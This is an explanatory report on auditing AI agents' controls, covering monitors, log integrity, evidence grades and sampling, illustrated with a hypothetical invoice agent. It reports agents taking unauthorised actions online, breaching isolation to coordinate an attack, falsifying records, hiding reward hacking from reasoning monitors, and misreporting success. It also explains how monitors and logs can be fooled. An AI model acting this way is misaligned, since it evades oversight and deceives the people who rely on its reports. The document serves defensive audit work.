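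Anthropic also ran its monitoring systems on the traces of the first three incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. The last figure may be low because auto mode has instructions to allow the intended parts of such exercises.

Another monitor, which reads traces after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, so Anthropic can't fix the monitor just by hiding the reasoning. A seeded error test would need to include both models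 whose reasoning explains harm away and models whose reasoning describes it openly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. A test of the connection would have shown that it worked as intended. An auditor would have had to question the design or examine what the model did to find the problem.

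### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

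A test of each agent's own restrictions might have missed this, because the gap was in the services the agents shared. An auditor doing a walkthrough could have listed every shared service, then left a harmless marker in one agent's environment and checked whether it was visible from another's. OpenAI has said that agents were already using such message boards during training in May, so a test that month could have revealed the problem well before the attack.

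A modest sample of traces would probably have worked too, unlike in Anthropic's case. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, 1.3% to 6% of them communicated, and a random sample of 60 traces would have had a 55% to 98% chance of including at least one of those. But someone would have had to read the traces carefully, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). Sampling the agents' final answers would have been less useful, because an agent could get a correct answer by forbidden means.

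Wijk and colleagues do not give a failure rate for the isolation, and their investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they knew made mistakes, to analyse about 1,300 traces. At least 96 of the traces contained falsified records of agents' actions, although the falsifications they found were small experiments.

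### How training led a model to mention fewer shortcuts

Some controls depend on what a model writes while it works. For example, a monitor may look for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

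To see how this affects a control, suppose a monitor flags every shortcut the model mentions. The model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rises in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions.

| | Shortcuts taken | Mentioned and flagged | Silent and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End of training | 126 | 80 | 46 |

The monitor's count falls by about 10% while the number of shortcuts rises by 26%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would show an even larger apparent improvement. In both cases the control runs every time, so a test for deviations would find nothing wrong.

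A direct check of the solutions would expose the problem. A seeded error test could also expose it, because the monitor's catch rate falls from 89% to 64%, but the auditor would have to use new examples from the trained model. The monitor would catch as many of the old traces as before, because they contain the open reasoning it was designed to read.

Google's finding comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the drop.

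### Checks that misled the person relying on them

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote the software. The person in charge had no formal training in software engineering. She approved plans and releases, while other agents reviewed the code and automated monitors watched the running system. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records. The study covers only one case and gives no failure rates, but it shows several ways a check can mislead.

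Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An auditor who read their logs would have seen a control running as designed. An output test, such as restoring a backup and opening the files, would have shown whether the practice could recover its records.

An audit of the system stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report's pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result. If 100 checks are due, 10 never run and two of the others fail, the pass rate calculated this way is 98% (88 of 90), although only 88% of the due checks passed. An auditor can find the missing checks by comparing the results with a list of every check that should have run.

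The operator came to distrust tests that had only ever passed, so she had agents recreate known faults to see whether the tests would fail. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with published security standards that nobody had consulted when building the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items, and testing them could not have revealed the 15 that were missing.

The most damaging failure came from a monitor that could act on its own findings. It flagged legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. An auditor who measured only how many faults the monitor missed would have overlooked this incident, because it began with a false alarm.

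## Whether the records of a control can be trusted

An auditor rarely watches a control at work. Most of the evidence comes from logs, settings and approvals that the company, its software or the agent itself produced. Suppose the invoice agent's log has an entry for a $12,000 payment, which the second check passed at 10:02 and a manager approved at 10:05. Before relying on the entry, the auditor needs to know four things:

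- whether the check and the approval really happened
- whether anyone could have changed the entry afterwards
- whether the log has an entry for every payment
- whether "passed" means that the check compared the invoice with its order, or only that a program finished running.

### What a single entry can show

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy. The confirmation shows only that software controlled by the agent's operators recorded a click from someone's account.

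The invoice agent's approvals should therefore include the amount, supplier and bank account, and go into a system that the agent can't write to. If an approval names only the invoice, the agent could change the account afterwards and the approval would still look genuine. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action, but doesn't require details such as the recipient. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) proposes that a separate policy layer make each authorisation and record it, along with the policy version and inputs it used.

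A record can be genuine even if the check it describes did nothing. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to scan code for passwords before a developer saved it. The program couldn't load its list of patterns because a piece of software was missing. It printed a warning that nobody noticed, treated the missing list as empty, and reported success.

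The invoice agent's second check could fail in the same way. If it logged "passed" whenever it timed out, the log would show no deviations even if the check had skipped 5,000 invoices. An entry that includes the order number and the two amounts compared is better evidence, because the auditor can repeat the comparison. Seeding errors in the invoices would also expose the fault.

### Four grades of evidence

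Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 according to who could tamper with them without being detected.

- **Grade 0** is the agent's own account, such as a monthly summary in which the invoice agent reports that every payment passed the second check.
- **Grade 1** is a log kept by the agent's provider. The agent can't edit it, but the provider or someone with access to the host computer can.
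- **Grade 2** is a log with digital signatures and an outside witness. The witness regularly receives a short fingerprint of the log, which would no longer match if anyone changed an old entry.
- **Grade 3** is a record made inside verified hardware. A protected part of the processor runs the software and signs a statement of which code it ran.

| Kind of tampering | Agent's own account | Provider's log | Signed log with outside witness | Verified hardware |
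|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its record | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The operator or host rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The provider rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The provider invents an entry before the log is signed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Someone compromises the hardware's own security | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

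The evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that the auditor's conclusion depends on. If the second check's results are in a witnessed log but its settings are in an ordinary file on the provider's computer, the evidence is grade 1. A more independent auditor does not make up for weak records. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, even an auditor appointed by a regulator detects no rewritten logs when working only from the provider's records. That result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement.

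A company can add signatures without reaching grade 2. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. The researchers added one to a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and writes its log, and made the harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them. It left out the model's reply in 14 and invented a sentence in the other 14. All 28 passed the chain's check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

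The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that software could add to but not edit, and the other 13 did not. A language model made these judgments from the source code. A second model, from another company, also found no framework that kept an independently checkable record.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an independent one. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, then asked models and panels of three people whether a copy had been altered. The best model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The panels flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

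### Genuine records with missing parts

A record can be safe from tampering and still cover only part of what the auditor needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander take an example from Certisyn, a company whose register tracks changes to public web pages. Certisyn excluded 82 of 3,413 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, it received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. The other eight involved compressed data cut off at the same limit. The fingerprints were correct for the parts Certisyn had read, and even verified hardware would have produced the same ones.

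If the invoice agent's second check read only the first ten pages of each invoice, it could pass an invoice with an improper charge on page 12. The log entry would be authentic, so a signature on it would not reveal the problem.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation was completed, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. If a record lacks this information, they would limit the auditor's conclusions to the part that was observed.

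Whole entries can also be missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. Dai and colleagues found this kind of gap in SWE-agent, a widely used harness they had not modified. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the message and asked for a single call, but saved neither the message nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records lacked tool calls the model had made. If the invoice agent's software did this, an auditor might never learn that the agent had tried to split a $12,000 payment in two.

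The party that receives an agent's request can also sign a receipt for it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) explains that an auditor can verify each receipt but can't tell whether the set is complete, because whoever runs the log may not return every receipt. Sending each receipt to several independent logs makes omissions harder to hide.

### Matching the log with outside records

An auditor can find missing and invented entries by comparing the agent's log with a record that neither the agent nor its operators produced. For the invoice agent, that could be a statement obtained directly from the bank. Checking each payment on the statement against the log reveals payments that are missing from the log. The auditor should also check that every payment in the log appears on the statement. A payment that doesn't appear there may have failed, may not have been processed yet, or may have been invented.

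Comparing totals is not enough. If the log omits 30 payments and includes 30 that never took place, the log and the list of actual payments will both have 100,000 entries.

The cause of an unmatched item may not be obvious. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logging system, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

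A bank statement cannot show whether the second check ran, so the auditor needs a different outside record. Suppose the check calls a hosted model once per invoice and the company's log shows 100,000 passes. If the model provider's records show only 95,000 calls, the check cannot have run on the other 5,000 invoices. Such records can be available. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, all of which exactly matched their own independent log.

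That independent log recorded the harness's messages to and from the model, and the programs it started. The researchers checked the log and the harness's records against each other. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or changed content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Adding more exceptions, some written after they had read the records, reduced the 37 to one. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method might work less well for an agent that runs for weeks.

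An outside record can also repeat a falsehood if it is made after the information has been changed. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before the model saw the result. The log of messages then contained the same false result as the harness's record. The log of programs revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because it had separately recorded how the test ended. Likewise, if someone changes a purchase order before the invoice agent reads it, the agent's log and the model provider's copy will match because both contain the changed order.

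Zhao notes that a claim such as "a manager approves every large payment" is easier to disprove than to support. One large payment with no recorded approval disproves it, provided the approval records are complete. To support it, the auditor needs outside records that would reveal any unapproved payment.

If a company loses an hour of approval records while moving its data, Zhao would call the affected cases undecidable and report the loss separately. Under the PCAOB's rule, such cases ordinarily count as deviations. The two approaches are compatible because Zhao is judging whether anyone broke the policy, while the PCAOB's rule concerns whether the auditor has enough evidence to rely on the control. An auditor can decline to rely on that hour's approvals without accusing the managers of failing to give them.

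*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors mark settings they can't inspect as unknown or not externally verifiable, instead of assuming they are correct.

### Proof that a check ran

Verified hardware can provide direct evidence that a check ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and responses. The guardrail and the agent run in a protected area of a cloud computer. For each response, the hardware signs a statement that identifies the guardrail's code and includes a fingerprint of the response. Anyone with the public code can verify the statement without seeing the developer's private instructions to the agent.

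In simulated attacks, the researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification failed every time. The system made responses about a third slower on average. It also needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, or only about $140 a month, instead of an ordinary one at $0.0104 an hour.

The proof does not show that the guardrail made the right decision. One of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and about four in ten of its flags were wrong. They warn developers not to present the proof as evidence of safety. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and design an agent to get around it.

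Suppose the invoice agent's second check produced such a proof every time it ran. Of the month's 49 wrong payments, 38 would come with a valid proof:

- The check ran on 19 invoices with errors it was designed to catch, but missed them.
- It also ran on about 19 of the 20 invoices with errors that no control addresses, if its skips are unrelated to errors.

The other 11 payments would have no proof because the check skipped them. The auditor could find them, and about 4,990 other skipped payments, by matching the proofs with the bank statement.

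The proof may also cover less of the check than it appears to. Jin and colleagues' guardrails sent requests to models run by other companies. The hardware confirmed which program sent each request, but not how the outside model produced its answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning. Proof that the package ran would not have revealed this, so they want auditors to record which rules were in force at the time.

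An agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a payment was below a limit without revealing the amount. But the method in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the hidden value is correct. If the agent entered a false amount, the proof would show only that the false amount was below the limit.

### Reports from other auditors

Auditors and customers often rely on a report about a vendor's controls instead of testing the controls themselves. In a SOC 2 report, a common type in the United States, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The reliability of such a report depends on how well the auditor did the work.

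In 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence for compliance reports. *Delve*, by DeepDelver, describes how little work they had to do to become "compliant". According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny.

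Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors issued the reports and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, Delve's chief executive apologised in April for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free repeat audits. The apology was not an admission of fabrication. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator, whereas the PIP breast implant case ended with a conviction for fraud.

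Concerns about template reports extend beyond Delve. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, as saying that any five cheap SOC 2 reports could be identical apart from the client's logo. This is one practitioner's view, and O'Brien's firm competes with the providers of such reports.

Many companies use the same controls, so similar wording in their audit reports does not prove that nobody did the work. An auditor who wants to rely on another auditor's report can ask which cases that auditor tested, then repeat a few of the tests using the original records.

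### When output tests avoid the problem

Output tests depend on records too, such as the purchase orders that an auditor compares with the invoice agent's payments. The auditor can use outside records instead, but each covers only part of what the auditor needs to check.

| What the auditor wants to know | Outside record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the company pay, and to which account? | Bank statement | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |
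| Does the account belong to the supplier? | Supplier's confirmation | Whether the company owed the money |
| Did the goods arrive? | Delivery company's record | Whether the price was right |
| What price did the two sides agree? | Supplier's copy of the contract | Whether the supplier and an employee colluded |

The auditor also has to obtain these records independently. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the phone number on it may reach the fraudster, so the auditor should use contact details that the company had before the bank account changed.

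An auditor with reliable outside records could identify wrong payments even if every entry in the company's logs were false. An auditor can also test some outputs without records, for example by running a program that a coding agent wrote. But the auditor still depends on access logs to check actions that leave no output, such as reading a confidential file.

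## What the two kinds of test catch together

Auditors who conclude that a control worked may examine fewer outputs, so if that conclusion is wrong, the output test is weaker too. The two tests together catch even fewer errors if the control and the auditor tend to miss the same ones.

### How reliance on controls shrinks a sample

The PCAOB's sampling standard expresses the trade-off as a formula, the audit risk model:

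AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Each term is the probability of something going wrong with an error too large for the auditor to tolerate.

- AR (audit risk) is the chance the auditor is willing to accept that such an error remains undetected after all the audit work.
- IR (inherent risk) is the chance that the error would arise if there were no controls.
- CR (control risk) is the chance that the company's controls would not prevent or detect it.
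- AP is the chance that the auditor's analytical procedures and other relevant output tests would miss an error that had got past the controls. An analytical procedure compares totals or trends with what the auditor expects, such as this month's payments with last month's.
- TD (test of details) is the chance the auditor can accept that a sample of individual items would miss an error that had got past everything else.

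The auditor chooses AR, estimates IR, CR and AP, and solves for TD. In the PCAOB's illustration, AR is 5% and IR is 100%. An auditor who relies on neither controls nor analytical procedures also sets CR and AP at 100%, so TD can be no more than 5%. If the controls would stop half of the errors and the analytical procedures would miss 30% of the rest, the maximum TD rises to 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%.

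The PCAOB's model is about amounts of money, but the same reasoning works for a rate of wrong outcomes. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with TD as the accepted risk, the auditor needs a clean sample of at least ln(TD) / ln(0.95) cases.

| CR | AP | Allowable TD | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 100% | 30% | 16.7% | 35 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
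| 10% | 100% | 50% | 14 |

Relying on controls, with control risk set at 50%, reduces the sample from 59 cases to 45. The analytical procedures reduce it further, to 22.

For a reliable agent, the sample remains large. The invoice agent makes 49 wrong payments a month, compared with the 5,000 it would make at a 5% failure rate. To rule out a rate as low as the agent's, an auditor with a TD of 33% would still need about 2,240 clean payments, instead of 6,100.

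The PCAOB says the formula is not meant to include every factor, though some auditors find it useful for planning. The formula also treats nonsampling risk as negligible, which is a poor assumption if a model judges the outputs. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, a clean sample of 59 outputs leaves a 9% risk instead of 5%.

### When auditors trust a control too much

An auditor who underrates a control does more output testing than necessary. One who overrates it may miss an error.

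Suppose an auditor sets CR at 50% and AP at 30%, then examines 22 cases and finds no failures. If the control stops nothing, the audit risk is about 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.33 = 10%, twice what the auditor intended. The risk is higher when the auditor relies more on a control that doesn't work. An auditor who sets CR at 10% and has no useful analytical procedures examines only 14 cases. If that control stops nothing, the audit risk is 49%, nearly ten times the intended level.

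The PCAOB requires auditors to revise their assessment of risk if they find errors they did not expect. But an auditor who has reduced the sample of outputs is less likely to find them. At a failure rate of 5%, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including a failure, compared with 68% for a sample of 22.

An average can also hide a missing control. The invoice agent's second check lets through 29 of the 200 errors it is designed to catch, or 14.5%. All 20 payments to accounts that a fraudster has changed get through, because no control addresses them. In total, 49 of 220 errors get through, or 22%. An auditor who used 22% as the control risk for all payments would need only 30 clean cases to rule out a failure rate of 5%. That would leave a 21% chance of missing fraud at that rate, not 5%. The PCAOB's rules prevent this by requiring auditors to assess control risk at the maximum for any assertion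 whose necessary controls are missing or ineffective.

### One sample for both tests

In a dual-purpose test, the auditor uses the same cases to test a control and the outcome. For each sampled payment, the auditor finds out whether the second check ran as prescribed and whether the payment was right. The PCAOB says the sample size should be the larger of the two that separate tests would need. For the invoice agent, that means 6,100 payments, although 60 would be enough to test whether the check ran.

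If skips are unrelated to errors, the month's 100,000 payments divide as follows:

| | Payment right | Payment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check ran | 94,962 | 38 |
| Check skipped | 4,989 | 11 |

A payment that was right after the check ran is only weak evidence that the check works, because 99.78% of payments would have been right without it. The 38 payments that were wrong even though the check ran point to a flaw in its design or its judgment. Half of them are errors the check does not look for, and running it more often would not have prevented any of the 38.

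The 4,989 payments that were correct even though the check was skipped are deviations. They count against the auditor's reliance on the check, but the company has no money to recover from them. For the 11 payments that were both skipped and wrong, the auditor still has to ask whether the check would have caught the error. The check was designed to catch ten of these errors and would have caught about nine.

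The table also shows that payments were wrong 0.04% of the time when the check ran and 0.22% of the time when it was skipped. An auditor has to estimate these rates from a sample. Even 6,100 random payments would include only about two wrong ones where the check ran, and would have a 49% chance of including any where it was skipped. A dual-purpose sample is an efficient way to collect both kinds of evidence, but it contains so few rare errors that a seeded error test is a much better way to measure a control's effect on them.

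### How often agents break a rule and still get the right result

Researchers have begun to publish similar tables for agents. The tables mostly record whether the agent followed its rules, not whether a separate control ran, but they raise the same question of how closely procedure and outcome are linked.

In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those broke at least one procedural requirement, such as having to tell a customer that a complaint must be confirmed in writing. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares a rule checker's results with a benchmark's verdict on whether each run succeeded, and its counts imply 456 runs.

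| | Followed rules, right outcome | Broke a rule, right outcome | Followed rules, wrong outcome | Broke a rule, wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 only | 25 | 52 | 1 | 42 |
| *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* | 65 | 160 | 53 | 178 |

When GPT-5.4 followed the rules in Yu and colleagues' tasks, it reached the right outcome 25 times out of 26, compared with 55% of the time when it broke one. In the other study, breaking a rule was almost unrelated to failing the task. Runs that broke a rule failed 53% of the time, and runs that followed the rules failed 45% of the time. There were 178 runs with both a violation and a failure, and 171 would be expected by chance. An auditor can't assume that a low deviation rate means few wrong outcomes, or the reverse.

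The number of violations found also depends on the method used to detect them. In 329 of Yu and colleagues' 466 cases, only a model judge found a violation. Fixed rules found one in the other 137, which make up 24% of the runs with the right outcome. The judge agreed with an expert on 88% of 120 runs, but the researchers had used those runs to develop it.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) reported a similar figure using only fixed rules. The researchers tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule. In 164 of those, the agent lacked a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records. The researchers left out 134 rules of conduct that required judging the conversation, so the true share of runs with a violation may be higher.

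A deviation can deserve attention even when it does no harm. *Willful Disobedience* recorded 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, but it might get the next sum wrong.

### Deviations that fall on the errors

The total of 49 wrong payments is based on the assumption that skips are unrelated to errors. If untidy invoices cause both, the second check might skip, for example, 25% of the 200 errors it should catch.

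- The check skips 200 × 0.25 = 50 errors, and all of them go through.
- It runs on the other 150 and misses 10%, so another 15 go through.

That makes 65 wrong payments instead of 29. With the 20 that no control addresses, the month's total rises from 49 to 85. The deviation rate can still be 5%, so a test of that rate would not reveal the difference.

The auditor could detect a concentration of errors among the skipped payments by using the log to choose which outputs to examine. In the original example, a random sample of 300 of the 5,000 skipped payments has a 48% chance of including a wrong one. If the skips concentrate on errors, the chance is 95%. The auditor could also submit seeded errors as ordinary invoices and count how many get through. With concentrated skips, 32.5% would get through instead of 14.5%. But this works only if the seeded invoices are as untidy as the real ones,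 because clean copies with a changed amount would not trigger the extra timeouts.

Skips can also result from how a system routes its work. In one workflow in *EAIR* (2026), a study of several agents working together in a company, 62.1% of episodes bypassed the only reviewer that had the relevant policy. A score for the final result did not show this. In another workflow, agents stopped 60 episodes with signs of trouble before they reached the customer, 35 of them at a single decision about whether to send a message. An auditor who looked only at what customers received would not learn how much depended on that decision.

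### Five ways to audit the invoice agent

The 49 wrong payments fall into three groups. The check skipped 10, it ran but missed 19, and the other 20 are of a kind that no control addresses. The table compares five audit designs by their chance of revealing at least one case from each group. It assumes that the log is complete and that people who examine payments make no mistakes.

With the random design, auditors examine 600 payments by hand. With the risk-weighted design, they split the 600 equally between the 2,000 payments with recently changed bank details and the other 98,000. With the combined design, they match the whole log, submit 50 seeded errors, and examine 300 payments with recently changed bank details and 300 that the check skipped.

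| Design | 10 skipped | 19 missed when the check ran | 20 with no control | Wrong payments found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the log with every payment | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Submit 50 seeded errors | 92% | 99% | 0% | 0 |
| Random sample of 600 outputs | 6% | 11% | 11% | 0.3 |
| Risk-weighted sample of 600 outputs | 3% | 6% | 95% | 3.1 |
| Combination | 100% | 99% | 95% | 3.7 |

The log and the seeded errors reveal faults in the check but do not identify any of the month's wrong payments. The log lists 5,000 skipped invoices without showing which are wrong, and the auditor created the seeded errors. The random sample could include a wrong payment from any source, but it probably won't include any. The combination does well mainly because it uses a different method for each source.

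If the 20 frauds were spread evenly across the month instead of being among the payments with changed bank details, the chance of finding one would fall from 95% to 11%. A better way to rank payments by risk would help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested two ways of ranking customer-service runs, some of which an agent had wrongly reported as successful. The 5% of runs that a simple text classifier ranked as riskiest contained 51% of the false successes. The riskiest 5% according to a model judge contained only 6%, hardly better than a random choice.

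If a ranking worked as well for invoices as that classifier did, the 5,000 payments it ranked riskiest would contain about 25 of the 49 wrong ones. A sample of 600 from that group would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment, while a random sample of all payments would need 6,100 to have the same chance. But the classifier had to learn from labelled failures, so it might not recognise a new type of fraud.

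Once an auditor knows where the bad payments come from, the company can look for them. It could run the check on the 5,000 skipped invoices and find about nine of the ten errors. It could also confirm all 2,000 changed bank accounts with the suppliers and find all 20 frauds. The 19 errors that the check examined and passed would be much harder to find. Seeded errors can show roughly how many there are, but not which payments contain them. To find those, the company needs a reviewer that does not share the check's weaknesses.

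### Experiments that combine checks

No published experiment seems to have compared complete audit designs on an agent in real use. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose such an experiment as future work, in which auditors with different degrees of independence would look for planted faults. The closest experiments combine several automatic checks on recorded test runs.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into the records of medical agents. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of them but passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of model judges caught 87%. Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% without the grader's reference answers.

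If the rules and the judges had missed faults independently, 0.29 × 0.13 = 3.8% of faults would have escaped both. About 3% actually did, so in this test each caught the faults the other missed at least as often as chance would predict. The researchers chose and inserted the faults themselves, and real ones may be harder to find.

Combining the two kinds of test also adds false flags. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule about the order in which an agent used its tools caught all 50 planted faults of one type, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the benchmark's checker had passed. The researchers wrote the rule after the fact, which probably inflates its catch rate. Some of the 27 runs may have broken the expected order without doing any harm, so an auditor should report them as possible deviations instead of wrong outcomes. If two reviewers of the invoice agent each flagged a different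 1% of correct payments, people would have to recheck about 2,000 false flags a month.

Luong and Sanyal (2026), in *REGATTA*, examined whether an auditor could save money by reading a company's test plan instead of running the tests. They had models write 180 sets of test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and asked a judge which of five planted faults each set ought to expose. They then ran the scenarios on an agent with those faults. The judge's predictions were wrong in about a third of cases. For scenarios written by one of the models, the judge expected 67% of the security weaknesses to be exposed, but only 20% were. The judge underestimated how many calculation errors would be exposed, predicting 20% when the actual figure was 38%, because a faulty calculation also affected answers to unrelated questions.

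In a partial repeat of the test with a newer model, predictions matched results 54% of the time, about what chance would produce. Two runs of the same scenarios agreed 92% of the time, so random variation between runs does not explain the mismatch. The judge may have predicted too many detections, since an expert who reviewed 25 of them from the original test rejected seven. Even so, the fact that a control looks sound on paper is poor evidence that it will catch a particular fault.

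### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer to look for the 19 errors that the check missed. Both miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of errors will get past both. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the formula for misses that are related:

Pr(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The square root comes from the definition of a correlation, which divides the covariance by both standard deviations. If ρ is 0, the formula gives p₁p₂. If ρ is 1 and the miss rates are equal, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

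If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.44, both miss 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 4.96% of errors, about five times as many as if they were independent. The invoice agent's check runs on 190 errors and misses 19. An independent second reviewer would miss about two of those 19, and one with this correlation would miss about nine.

Correlated misses affect how auditors should use the audit risk model. The PCAOB describes the model's risks as independent, but defines TD as the chance of missing an error that has already got past the controls. The formula is therefore correct even when misses are correlated, as long as the auditor uses the reviewer's miss rate on those errors rather than its average miss rate. The correlated reviewer misses 10% of all errors but 50% of those that the check missed. If the check had missed every remaining failure, an auditor who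 wanted to rule out a 5% failure rate would need about 120 clean cases. With the 10% average, the auditor would stop at 66.

The figure of 0.44 comes from an experiment on a different task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

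Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 and converts it into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling, in which n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) votes. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 votes, and at that correlation adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded 2.18 to two and worked backwards to a correlation of 0.44. Using 0.39 instead would lower the joint miss rate from 5% to 4.5%. Neither figure measures how often two reviewers miss the same wrong payment.

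Better models do not necessarily have more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though they come from different companies. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models whose weights anyone can download was only 0.07.

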